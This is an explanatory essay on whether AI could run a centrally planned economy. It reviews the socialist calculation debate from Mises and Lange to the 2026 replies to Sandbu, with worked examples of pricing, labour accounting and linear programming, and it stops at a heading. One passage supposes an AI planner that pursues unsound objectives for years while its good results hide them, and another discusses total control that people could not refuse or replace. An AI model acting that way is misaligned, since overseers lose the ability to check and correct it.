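# Economies planned by supercomputers: could they bring abundance, or total control?

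## What it would mean for computers to plan an economy

In a planned economy, a central authority decides for the whole country what to produce, what to invest in and who gets the machines, buildings and materials. The Soviet Union is the best-known example. Since 1920 economists have argued about whether such an authority could use resources as well as markets do, which they call the socialist calculation debate. Since the 1960s some supporters of planning have hoped that computers would settle the debate in their favour, and progress in artificial intelligence has revived that hope.

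### The dispute of 2026

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, wrote that AI might make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time, if it fulfils at least part of what its developers promise. He observed that most commentators expect AI to intensify present-day capitalism, but he thought it could instead be used to run the planned economy that many people wanted in the twentieth century and nobody could make work. His opening paragraphs appear in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from INDEP, a network of people who work on democratic planning.

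Sandbu was challenging Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no single mind can have all the facts needed to allocate resources, because they are scattered among millions of people. Sandbu wrote that a "super-AI" with all the data our devices record about every transaction "would surely bury Hayek". It might even do without prices, because it could predict who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than prices can summarise this information.

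Replies came within days. One of the longest was the economist Craig Pirrong's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. He argued that recorded data are a small part of what good decisions need. A model may guess which car a person would buy, but it has much less evidence of how much free time that person would give up for more income, and the answer may change from one day to the next. Machines also break, and workers find better ways to use them that they never write down. Pirrong also pointed out a circularity. Sandbu's AI would learn about tastes and technology partly from the prices people pay, but if the AI allocates the resources itself, people stop making those transactions and the AI loses that data. This second objection seems harder to answer, because a more capable AI does not remove it, but it is weaker against a planner who leaves shops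 and wages alone and plans only what happens upstream of them.

Saifedean Ammous, an economist who follows Ludwig von Mises, thought the discussion of knowledge was a mistake. In a post in the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), he argued that the problem with a planned economy is its lack of owners. Nobody in it gains from using capital well or loses from using it badly, so in his view nobody can calculate profit and loss, however much data the computer has. This, he says, is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of workers, suppliers and customers while a minister in a small socialist country such as Soviet-era Estonia could not. Pirrong rejects the same proposal, but his reasons are hard to reconcile with Ammous's. If Ammous is right, planners still couldn't calculate profit and loss even if they filled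 every gap in the data that Pirrong lists.

A third reply concedes more to Sandbu. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension investor APG, allows that AI could perhaps work out how many shoes and trousers people need today and who can make them most cheaply. But it argues that much of the relevant information does not exist yet. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and Apple learned how many people wanted one by making it. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) had already argued that people likewise do not know which jobs they prefer until they have considered the options.

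At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, has cited Hayek to argue against gathering everybody's knowledge for one central intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026. The economist Donald Boudreaux, who signs his blog posts DBx, highlighted the report and added that AI can replace markets no better than an abacus can (DBx, 2026). The left-wing writer Evgeny Morozov argues that the debate moved long ago from calculation to creativity and experiment, and that socialists still lack a robust theory of how people act through technology. He made this case in a lecture at the London School of Economics, summarised in INDEP's *Recording Of Socialism After AI Talk By Evgeny Morozov Uploaded* (2026). On that view, Sandbu has reopened a debate whose terms are out of date.

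The question is whether a computer system with authority over an economy's resources could leave people better off than markets would, and keep doing so as tastes and techniques change, while the people living under it keep the power to refuse its decisions or replace it. Issuing a plan would not be enough, since any authority can do that. A fair comparison would not set an ideal planner against actual markets, or ideal markets against Soviet planning. It would also take into account that the markets of the coming years will be full of AI. Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents whose reasoning people cannot follow may make market prices harder to read, which would weaken the price signals that Hayek's followers want to protect.

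### The terms

The planner is the authority, human or computer, that decides how an economy's resources are used. A school kitchen works this way on a small scale, with one cook deciding the menu and portions for three hundred children. Central planning extends this to the whole economy and replaces exchange between independent owners with one authority's plan.

In a market, people trade what they own on terms they agree between themselves. The price is the amount of money paid for one unit. A stallholder may ask £3 for a box of strawberries in the morning and £1 just before closing, and a passer-by who knows nothing about the harvest or the weather can still see that strawberries have become easier to get. Markets are only one way to spread decisions among many people. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as arguing for decentralisation in general and settling on the market as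 its form.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up. If a planner uses steel for a bridge and its best other use is in a hospital, the opportunity cost is the value the steel would have had in the hospital. Mises's original objection to planning was that without market prices for such goods, nobody could tell which use wastes less.

An objective function is the formula that defines what the planner tries to maximise, and it is the standard by which the planner compares possible plans. A car's navigation system has one too. Given the same map and traffic, it picks the motorway if the driver asks for the shortest time, but it may pick a different road if the driver asks for the least fuel.

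An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If one child has an apple and would prefer an orange, and her neighbour has an orange and would prefer the apple, their lunch is not Pareto efficient until they swap. If one child has all the fruit and wants to keep it, the lunch is also Pareto efficient. Streetwise Professor points out that an economy has many Pareto efficient allocations, which differ greatly in what each person gets. So a planner told only to "be efficient" would not know which one to aim for.

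### Four claims that need separate arguments

People who say that a computer could plan an economy are usually making four claims: that the computer can calculate the plan, that it can get the data the plan depends on, that people will follow the plan, and that the plan's goals are good.

None of the four claims, about computation, data, compliance and goals, guarantees another. Suppose a planner runs a town's bread supply with a program that finds the cheapest baking and delivery schedule in a second. If the program uses last year's sales, the bakers ignore the schedule, and the formula counts loaves baked whether or not anybody eats them, only the claim about computation holds. If the planner instead knows exactly what every oven can bake and how much bread everyone wants, but the computer is too slow to finish the schedule before morning, the bakers still ignore it and the formula is still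 wrong, only the claim about data holds. The bakers might also follow a schedule exactly when it is badly computed, based on false figures and designed for a foolish goal. Or the planner might want everyone to be well fed but lack the data, computing power and cooperation to achieve it.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". If that is all a market is, a faster device should replace it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed a nationwide network to the authorities in 1962, which alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to set up a special task force. Yet the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off, as an article from the IMF (2025) notes. This history shows that the arrival of computers did not rescue an existing planned economy,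 but it does not refute Lange, because nobody tried his proposal with good machines.

Electricity markets show what computers can allocate when buyers and sellers supply the data. In much of the United States, a central operator collects offers from power stations and bids from buyers, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes, and runs an optimisation program that decides which stations generate. Pirrong, on Streetwise Professor, compares this to the planning that Lange proposed. But the figures come from companies that own the stations and stand to lose money on a bad offer, so the example doesn't show that a planner could find those figures itself.

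The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, separate computation from data with some simple mathematics. They model a headquarters and its local managers, for instance a café chain with two similar branches, and ask who should own the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort. Let α be the share of the return from working with headquarters that the manager could still get alone. If headquarters can handle the information from both cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more when

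λ > 1 + 3α.

If it can handle only one of them, the requirement doubles to λ > 2(1 + 3α). With α at 0.2, joint direction then has to multiply returns by more than 3.2, rather than by more than 1.6. More processing power therefore favours the centre. But this assumes that the managers can pass on what they know to headquarters. If they can't, the model implies that the managers should own the cafés, even if a central planner has unlimited computing power.

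Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is loosening both constraints, and they expect this to lead to larger firms and more central control. Their model is about firms, which trade with outsiders at market prices. It also assumes that the parties agree on whichever form of ownership yields the most in total, so it doesn't cover whose interests headquarters serves. The model supports part of what Sandbu says about computation and data, but it doesn't cover the goals of a national planner.

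Brunnermeier, writing about finance, argues that people can neither fully specify an AI agent's objectives nor check them from outside when it represents the world in ways they cannot translate into their own concepts. The same problem applies to any AI planner. A planner might run the economy well for years while pursuing an aim that later turns out badly, so good results would not show that its objectives were sound.

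The four claims are logically separate, but in practice they affect one another. People who distrust a planner's goals, or expect it to use their answers against them, have a reason to give false answers, so poor compliance also makes the planner's data less reliable.

### Abundance and total control

Abundance here means that everyone can have plenty of most goods, though some goods stay scarce. A planned economy is not abundant by definition, since planning only means that someone decides how to use the economy's resources, and those resources may be few. Britain's wartime food rationing, for example, was a plan for distributing scarce food. Whether a planner can make a country rich depends on the four claims above, as well as on energy, materials and technology.

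Total control means that one authority decides what people may do and have, and they cannot refuse, leave or replace it. Planning does not by definition involve total control either. The definition allows for a planning agency that voters can dismiss, in a country that people may leave and where nobody has to accept the job the plan suggests. Critics of planning doubt that such an agency would stay that way for long, but this is an empirical claim about power and needs its own evidence.

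Something close to total control could also arise with no plan at the start. APG's column describes a hypothetical AI company that controls much of production, information and decision-making and works closely with the government, and raises the question of how far that would be from central planning. Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the technology that promises higher productivity may also concentrate power on a global scale and undermine political institutions, unless people strengthen the local foundations those institutions rest on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put more weight on accountability than on centralisation as such. If they are right, whether anybody can hold a planner to account for its decisions matters more than how many it makes.

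### A century of the argument

- 1920: Mises argues that a planner without market prices for capital goods cannot compare costs.
- 1936: Lange replies that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error.
- 1939: The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich publishes a method for finding the best production plan under limited resources.
- 1945: Hayek publishes "The Use of Knowledge in Society".
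- 1962: Glushkov proposes his computer network for the Soviet economy.
- 1971: Chile's government begins Cybersyn, a project to manage industry by telex and computer, which a coup ends in 1973.
- 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.
- 1993: Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue in *Towards a New Socialism* that modern computers can plan a whole economy.
- 2016: Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicts that data will enlarge the role of planning.
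- 2025: Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot.
- 2026: Sandbu's article brings the question to a wide readership.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now work on long tasks alone or in large teams, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also review contracts, build websites, and have solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. This strengthens the claim about computation.

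The position on data is more mixed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that by 2025 a model could already take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. They also describe how detailed till records now give Walmart's headquarters knowledge of local demand that once only a shopkeeper had. They grant that rare situations and unusual tastes remain difficult because past data contain few examples of them, but they expect that difficulty to shrink.

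In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make the main decisions for a small online shop, rather than only give advice. The model made some very bad choices, and the shop failed to make a profit. That model was much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to how a current one would do. Planning an economy would also be harder than running a shop, because a planner that had replaced the markets for steel, machines and land would have no market prices to look up, whereas a shop can see what its suppliers charge.

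## Comparing costs without market prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that a socialist planner could not tell which way of making something wastes least. He accepted that the planner might know exactly which consumer goods people needed most, and he allowed people to trade their rations and use money to do so. His objection concerned capital goods, the things people use to make other things, such as steel, machines and railway track. Under socialism the community owns all of them, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no market prices for the planner to compare. Economists now call this the calculation problem.

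A small example shows what he meant. Engineers have two equally good designs for a footbridge. Design 1 uses 10 tonnes of steel and 500 hours of labour. Design 2 uses 4 tonnes and 800 hours. Design 1 saves 300 hours but takes 6 more tonnes of steel, so it is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 300 ÷ 6 = 50 hours. If a tonne is worth 30 hours, design 1 costs the equivalent of 800 hours and design 2 costs 920. If a tonne is worth 80 hours, design 1 costs 1,300 and design 2 costs 1,120. The engineers cannot work out the value of steel from their drawings, because it depends on what everybody else could do with the steel and with the workers' time.

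### The argument in five premises

1. Producers can make most goods in many different ways, often through long chains of intermediate products.
2. These methods use different inputs, which people measure in different units, such as tonnes, hours and litres.
3. To find the least wasteful method, the planner must express all the inputs in one common unit that reflects what they are worth in other uses.
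4. For capital goods, only exchange produces such values, in the form of prices.
5. Only separate private owners can exchange capital goods.

A planner who owns all the capital goods therefore cannot compare the costs of different methods. Mises's example was a new railway that would make some transport cheaper. To find out whether the saving justified the expense, the planner would have to add up iron, coal, machines and hours of work without prices to put them in a common unit. Mises wrote that the planner would still decide for or against the railway, but only on vague estimates.

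Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, reduce the argument to three steps: without private property in capital goods there is no market for them, without that market there are no prices that reflect scarcity, and without those prices there is no rational calculation. They add that Mises saw the problem as one of knowledge. Ammous, who also follows Mises, thinks that framing it in terms of knowledge misses the point. Mises's supporters therefore disagree about why the fifth premise matters.

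The first two premises are hard to dispute, although Mises named some exceptions to the conclusion. A farmer living alone can weigh more pasture against more hunting without keeping accounts, since there are few steps between the work and the meal. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep using the methods it inherited from a market. State-owned firms in a market economy can calculate too, because they can see what private firms pay. A planner could also reject some methods without knowing any values. If a third bridge design took 12 tonnes of steel and 900 hours, it would be worse than the other two whatever steel was worth.

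### Planning in physical units

Otto Neurath, the Austrian philosopher and economist whom Mises was answering, rejected the third premise. He had studied war economies, in which governments allocated goods by quantity, and in 1919 he proposed running a peacetime economy similarly. He thought planners could draw up several complete plans, describe the housing, food and working hours each would bring, and let people choose between them by judgement, without reducing steel and labour to a single number.

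Physical quantities are enough to detect some waste. Suppose the planner builds the footbridge by method 1, while a boatyard builds a boat using 5 tonnes of steel and 1,000 hours of work. Another design for the boat would take 10 tonnes and 600 hours. If the bridge team changes to method 2, it frees 6 tonnes of steel but needs 300 more hours. If the boatyard then changes to the other design, it uses 5 of those tonnes and saves 400 hours. The country still gets the bridge and the boat, with a tonne of steel and 100 hours of work to spare.

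That reasoning uses no prices, which is a point in Neurath's favour. But the planner can avoid such waste everywhere only if all the workshops trade labour for steel at roughly the same rate. In the example, the boatyard used 80 hours of labour to save a tonne of steel, while the bridge team declined to use 50. A common rate, which Neurath thought he could do without, would have prevented this.

His method seems better suited to choosing goals. Mises accepted that people can prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil without calculation, and that money cannot measure the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. The calculation problem arises once people have chosen the wine and somebody must decide how to make it.

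The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott defend part of Neurath's idea in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), though they agree that his 1919 proposals were highly problematic in peacetime. They point out that a butterfly finds nectar with little wasted effort even though its nervous system does no arithmetic, and they suggest that a planner might one day balance a whole economy by similar methods. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the butterfly's effort and the nectar are both energy, which gives it a common measure of cost and benefit that a planner would still have to find.

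### Counting hours of work

Mises thought that the hour of work was the only unit that could conceivably replace money in a socialist economy, and he thought it would fail. Cottrell and Cockshott agree with the first half of this and reject the second. They define the labour value of a product as the hours that people spend on it directly plus the hours contained in its inputs:

vᵢ = λᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

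Here vᵢ is the labour value of product i, λᵢ is the direct labour in one unit of it, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of product j that one unit of it uses up. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 16 hours of direct work and 2 tonnes of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 4 hours and a tenth of a tonne of steel. Then steel = 16 + 2 × coal, and coal = 4 + 0.1 × steel, which gives labour values of 30 hours for a tonne of steel and 7 for a tonne of coal. With steel at 30 hours a tonne, building the bridge by method 1 takes less labour.

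Mises's main objection to labour accounting was that it leaves out the scarcity of natural materials. He imagined two goods that each contain ten hours of labour, one of which uses twice as much of a raw material as the other. Under labour accounting they cost the same, even if the material is running short.

Cottrell and Cockshott reply that markets also fail to conserve resources, and they cite the farming that led to the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s. They would make industries that use up a scarce resource pay for research into substitutes. They also suggest that a planner could count the labour needed to produce the most difficult unit, instead of the average labour per unit.

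This last suggestion answers much of the objection, but hours of work measure scarcity well only where more work can relieve it. If miners have to work poor seams to supply more steel, so that the next tonne takes 60 hours, labour accounting correctly favours method 2. If the steelworks are already running at full capacity, however, no amount of extra work would yield another tonne this year. The next tonne then has no labour content to measure, although builders would still give up a great deal to have it.

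Mises also objected that an hour of skilled work is not the same as an hour of simple work, and that without a market any conversion rate between them would be arbitrary. Cottrell and Cockshott treat a skill like a machine that wears out. If training a welder takes 4,000 hours of her own and other people's time, and she then works for 20,000 hours, each hour she works includes 0.2 hours of training and counts as 1.2 hours. This method accounts for skills acquired through training, but not for rare talent. For differences between workers with the same training, they propose that the workers and their colleagues set grades.

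Labour accounting also ignores when people did the work. An hour spent building a dam ten years ago counts the same as an hour worked last week, although society has waited ten years for the return. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that this causes errors but expect them to be small. They distrust the usual remedy, discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits, because it can make the huge cost of dismantling a nuclear power station look trivial.

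Their planner uses shop prices as well as labour hours. Workers receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them in shops, where an authority adjusts prices until supply roughly matches demand. If a coat contains 10 hours of labour and sells out at a price of 13 hours, the planner makes more coats. If a kettle contains 4 hours and sells only at 3, the planner makes fewer kettles. The prices show what people want, but the planner still depends on labour values to decide whether to make the coats with more machines or with more tailors.

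Cottrell and Cockshott also accuse Mises of a double standard. He admits that calculation in money has serious defects but says that it always suffices in practice, while he treats two defects in labour accounting as fatal. They have a point, since a rough measure may be good enough. They add that market prices reflect what people can pay for, so higher profits on luxury cars than on simple housing do not prove that the cars are a better use of resources. Neither point shows how large the errors of labour accounting would be. In the bridge example, where the labour value of steel is 30 hours a tonne, the error reverses the choice whenever steel is worth more than 50.

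### Barone's equations

In *The Ministry of Production* (1908), twelve years before Mises wrote, the Italian economist Enrico Barone described a planner who compares costs without a market in capital goods. In his model, the state owns the land and the factories, and there is no money. The ministry keeps a table of "equivalents" between goods, but only for its accounts. People earn by working, receive a share of what the state's property yields, and spend or save as they choose.

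Barone looked for the equivalents at which no further change could benefit some people enough to compensate those who lost. He found that producers must use the cheapest available methods and that the equivalent of each product must equal its cost of production. The same conditions hold in a perfectly competitive market. He counted as many equations as unknowns, so the system has a definite solution.

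If Barone is right, the fourth premise is false as a matter of logic. Once people's wishes, the stock of resources and the methods of production are given, they determine the relative values of steel and labour, whether or not anybody trades. But his results support the third premise. He showed that a state that counted only labour as a cost would waste its land and machines. The ministry would also have to offer people a reward for saving, a form of interest, which many socialists wanted to abolish. Barone expected this reward to rise sharply.

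He did not think the ministry could calculate the answer in advance. If every product had one fixed recipe, he wrote, the ministry could conceivably collect everybody's wishes and solve the equations on paper, though the work would be gigantic. The greater difficulty is that recipes can vary. Builders can use less steel and more labour, as with the two bridge methods, and the ministry would have to make choices like this across the whole economy.

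### Lange's planning board

Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, proposed that a planning board could find the values by trial and error. He distinguished between "price" as the rate at which owners exchange goods in a market and "price", more generally, as the terms on which alternatives are available. Lange argued that a planner needs prices only in the second sense, and that a board can announce such terms without private owners.

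Cottrell and Cockshott describe the procedure, which works as follows.

1. People choose their jobs and buy consumer goods in response to wages and prices, much as they do now.
2. The board posts a price for every capital good, and managers must take it as given.
3. Each manager follows two rules. The first is to choose the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost at the posted prices.
4. The second rule is to produce up to the point where marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, equals the price of the product. Heads of whole industries use the same rule when they decide whether to build new plants.
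5. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and starts again.

Other economists of the 1930s proposed variations. The best known is Abba Lerner, who put the weight on the rule about marginal cost.

Suppose 50 teams each have to build a footbridge and 50 boatyards each have to build a boat, using the methods described above. The board posts prices in hours of labour. The bridge teams save steel only if a tonne costs more than 50 hours, and the boatyards only if it costs more than 80. When the steelworks produces 600 tonnes, one more tonne costs 40 hours to make, and when it produces 700, one more costs 60. The board first guesses a price of 40 hours a tonne.

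| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of a tonne of steel | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| Cost of a bridge, method 1 or method 2 | 900 or 960 | 1,100 or 1,040 |
| Cost of a boat with 10 tonnes or 5 tonnes | 1,000 or 1,200 | 1,200 or 1,300 |
| Steel that bridge teams order | 500 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Steel that boatyards order | 500 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Steel that the steelworks offer | 600 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
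| Result | 400 tonnes short | Supply equals demand |

In the second round the bridge teams use less steel, because saving a tonne takes them 50 hours, while the boatyards keep using it, because saving a tonne would take them 80. The board saw only that managers had ordered more steel than the steelworks offered, and it never learned either figure.

In 1920 Mises considered a similar case, in which a coal syndicate sells to an iron syndicate and the community owns both. He held that no price could form between them unless each owned its own means of production, but he gave little argument for this. In the earlier example, a usable price does form without private owners, provided that managers follow the two rules and the board reacts to shortages. Whether salaried managers would follow the rules is a separate question, but the claim that only exchange between owners can produce such a price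 looks too strong.

Lange's scheme would also work less well in a real economy than in this example. In the first round, managers order 400 tonnes more steel than exists. If the steelworks have already delivered to whoever ordered first, some teams have half-built bridges and no steel, and the people waiting for those bridges have to change their plans. Lavoie, an economist in Mises's tradition, pressed this objection, and Cottrell and Cockshott share it. They write that a market can cope with such mismatches because the goods go to whoever pays most, but they do not see how Lange's board would stop the shortages from spreading.

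The rounds may also fail to reach a balance. Suppose there are no boatyards, but 100 bridge teams and a fixed 700 tonnes of steel. At a price of 49 hours, every team uses method 1 and they order 1,000 tonnes in total. At 51, every team uses method 2 and they order 400. At exactly 50, the two methods cost the same, so the teams have no reason to prefer either, and somebody has to assign half of them to each method. Lange later wrote that he had assumed his procedure would reach a balance, though he noted that real markets have the same weakness.

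Even if the procedure settles, it takes time. Hayek replied to Lange in 1940 that conditions change constantly, so prices must adjust quickly, and he expected a board to adjust them more slowly than a market would. The board would have to notice each shortage, agree on a new price and announce it to every manager. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that planning is in trouble if it can't keep pace with changes in tastes and techniques, but they think modern computers are fast enough.

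Mises also replied that markets leave investment decisions, such as whether to close one plant and put the money into another, to capitalists who buy shares and make loans at their own risk, rather than to managers who follow rules. A new steelworks may run for forty years, and this year's price of 60 hours is a poor guide to what steel will be worth in the final year. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that such decisions can't be reduced to simple rules, but they deny that only people who might win or lose a fortune can make them well. They would give the task to experts who answer to a democratic public.

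Lange himself seems to have lost confidence in his scheme. *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987) reports that he promised to answer Hayek in the autumn of 1940 but did not do so for a quarter of a century. In 1945 he declined to revise his study for a second edition because it was so far from his views by then. Kowalik attributes this to Lange's move towards a mixed economy with a fully developed market.

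### Lange and the computer

In 1967, Lange described his earlier procedure as a way of solving equations. He said that if he were rewriting his essay, he would answer Hayek, "so what's the trouble?" In his view, an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, without the delays and swings of a real market.

A computer can run the two rounds above very quickly, but somebody must first give it the figures for bridges, boats and steelworks. In the 1936 procedure, managers kept those figures to themselves and sent in orders, and shoppers revealed what they wanted by buying things at each new price. The computer, by contrast, needs to know in advance how people would respond to prices that no shop has ever charged. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend planning, agree with Mises that it is unrealistic to expect planners to have this information, so their own scheme lets shops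 discover demand as they go.

The essay is more cautious than its best-known lines. Lange accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment. Markets, in his view, had never handled this well because current prices reflect current conditions. The planner would choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and calculate future shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of a scarce resource would contribute to that goal.

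### Lavoie's reinterpretation

For decades most economists believed that Lange had won the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott trace the standard account to Abram Bergson and other writers of the 1940s and 1950s. In that account, Barone had refuted Mises in advance by showing that a planned economy could in principle reach the same result as a market. Hayek then retreated to the weaker claim that planners could not solve so many equations in practice, and Lange showed that they did not have to solve them.

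Don Lavoie challenged this history in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), arguing that the two sides were asking different questions. Lange and his followers asked whether a planner could find the right values when tastes, resources and methods are given. Mises and Hayek asked how anybody finds them while all of these keep changing. On Lavoie's reading, the main problem was that planners could not write the equations down, not that there were too many to solve. He even criticised Hayek for raising the difficulty of solving them, since this suggested that better computers might settle the matter.

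Mises's article gives Lavoie good support. In it, Mises states plainly that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, and that no real economy is unchanging. Barone's equations take the data as given, so it is hard to believe that he had already answered Mises. Barone himself did not think he had shown that planning was practicable. His article has many citations but few recent readers, according to the abstract of *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, and this lack of readers may have helped the standard account survive.

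But Lavoie's reading does not fit everything Mises wrote. Mises also argued that one human mind is too weak to grasp the importance of countless capital goods without a system of calculation. Cottrell and Cockshott quote this passage and reply that planners now have more than a human mind to use. They add that Mises meant an economy in which the same events recur forever, whereas Lange's board responds when conditions change. So Mises had not refuted Lange in advance, just as Barone had not refuted Mises.

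Opinion moved towards Lavoie as the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1990 the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had been sympathetic to socialism, wrote in the New Yorker that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues report that several scholars have reopened the question since 2010. One of them, Duncan Foley, again describes the problem as finding a very large number of prices, which is the reading Lavoie rejected. He notes that computers can now handle problems of that size.

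### Where scarcity values could come from

Most participants accept that a planner needs to know how scarce each input is relative to the others. Lange joked that a socialist ministry should put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem. The economist Fritz Machlup later wrote that authors on central planning no longer doubted that planners need a price mechanism (quoted in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*, 2014). Neurath is the clearest exception, but his approach helps little with choices like the one between the two bridges. The first three premises therefore hold for any large and changing economy.

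The dispute is about the last two. Barone showed that scarcity values follow from the data, and Lange described how a board could find them without private owners. In the steel example, a competitive market would have reached the same 60 hours as Lange's board. But the example assumes that every workshop already knows its two methods and what each costs. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* argues that people learn such things only where they can own businesses and try to profit from them. If that is right, a planner that abolished private ownership would lose some of the information that Barone's equations and Lange's managers rely on.

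## Computing a plan for millions of goods

Suppose the planner knows every workshop's methods, every stock of materials and exactly what people want, and that everyone will follow the plan. The planner must still compute the plan. Whether a computer could do this for a whole economy depends on what it has to compute. Adding up the materials needed for a given list of products is easy, even when the list is very long. Choosing the best list, and the best way to make everything on it, takes far more computation.

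### Adding up the inputs

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis to work out how much of each good an economy must produce in total. It starts from an input-output table, which shows how much of each product goes into one unit of every other product.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. People outside these two industries want 8 tonnes of coal and 2 tonnes of steel, which economists call final demand. The mines and steelworks have to produce more than that, because they also supply each other:

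coal = 0.5 × steel + 8

steel = 0.2 × coal + 2

The answer is 10 tonnes of coal and 4 tonnes of steel. The steelworks use 2 tonnes of the coal and the mines use 2 tonnes of the steel, which leaves exactly the final demand. For any number of goods, economists write this as

x = Ax + d

where x is the list of total outputs, A is the input-output table and d is the list of final demands.

A computer can solve this by repeated correction. The planner might first set targets of 8 tonnes of coal and 2 of steel. Making these uses up 1 tonne of coal and 1.6 tonnes of steel, so the planner raises the targets to 9 and 3.6. The extra output needs inputs too, so the planner raises the targets again, to 9.8 and 3.8, then to 9.9 and 3.96. The remaining error shrinks to a tenth every two rounds.

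In a 1990 paper, Cockshott argued that this work stays manageable for a whole economy. He calculated that if each of n products uses k others on average, the work grows in proportion to kn log(1/ε), where ε is the error the planner will accept. With 12 million products and 100 inputs each, one round takes 1.2 billion multiplications. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would finish fifty rounds in a minute.

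The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that Cockshott's method is fast but denies that it solves the planning problem. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he points out that mathematicians have had such methods since the early nineteenth century. They work only after somebody has decided how much of every final good to produce and picked a single method for making each one. Somebody would have to choose between the two footbridge designs, one using more steel and the other more labour, before the calculation began. Cockshott stated the fuller problem in later papers, but according to Shalizi he did not work out how much longer it takes to solve.

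In a more recent proposal, *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Samothrakis (2020) found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. His model improves on Leontief's by letting the inputs per unit change with the scale of production. A planner could ask a dairy how much milk it needs for one pound of cheese, then for two and for three, and fit a curve to the answers. But the model is similarly limited to calculating what it takes to meet a given demand, and production units would have to find better methods themselves. Samothrakis wants to use it to supply people with necessities and would keep markets for other goods.

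### Choosing what to make

Kantorovich needed a different method because Soviet industry had to choose between ways of using the same machines and materials. His method, linear programming, finds the best value of a linear goal within linear limits on resources. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both its inputs and its results.

Suppose the planner has 100 hours of labour and 60 tonnes of steel. One unit of product A takes 2 hours and 1 tonne, and the planner values it at 3 points. One unit of product B takes 1 hour and 1 tonne, and counts for 2 points. The problem is to

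maximise 3A + 2B

while keeping 2A + B ≤ 100 and A + B ≤ 60.

If the planner makes only A, it runs out of labour after 50 units and scores 150 points. If it makes only B, it runs out of steel after 60 units and scores 120. The best plan is 40 units of A and 20 of B, which uses up both resources and scores 160. No plan can score higher, because adding the two limits together gives 3A + 2B ≤ 160, and the left-hand side is the planner's score.

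The same calculation gives each resource's shadow price, which here is the number of points one more unit would add. With 101 hours, the planner could make 41 units of A and 19 of B, for 161 points. With 61 tonnes of steel, it could make 39 of A and 22 of B, also for 161 points. Both shadow prices are therefore 1.

Suppose an engineer proposes product C, which takes 3 hours and 2 tonnes of steel and is worth 4 points. At the shadow prices, its inputs are worth 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 points, so the planner should reject it. Recalculating the whole plan confirms this. Making one unit of C leaves 97 hours and 58 tonnes, enough for 39 units of A and 19 of B, and the total falls to 159 points.

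So the planner can compare steel and labour in a common unit even though nobody trades either, as Barone's equations implied. But these prices are valid only near the current plan. Once the planner has 120 hours of labour, for example, steel is the only limit and more hours add nothing.

The prices also depend on the goal. Suppose the planner has the same methods and resources as before but wants as many matching pairs of A and B as possible. It can make 30 of each, which uses all the steel and leaves 10 hours of labour idle. Labour was scarce under the earlier goal, but now another hour is worth nothing.

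Shalizi stressed this dependence in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the essay that started his exchange with Cockshott's supporters. Before the computer can start, somebody has to say how many towels are worth giving up for more nappies, and likewise for every other consumer good. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, for instance three nappies to each towel, and producing as many such sets as possible. As Shalizi says, the planner then has to choose the proportions instead. Sales in shops could supply many of the weights, as in Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme, but whose wishes ought to count is a moral question.

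### From millions of goods to billions

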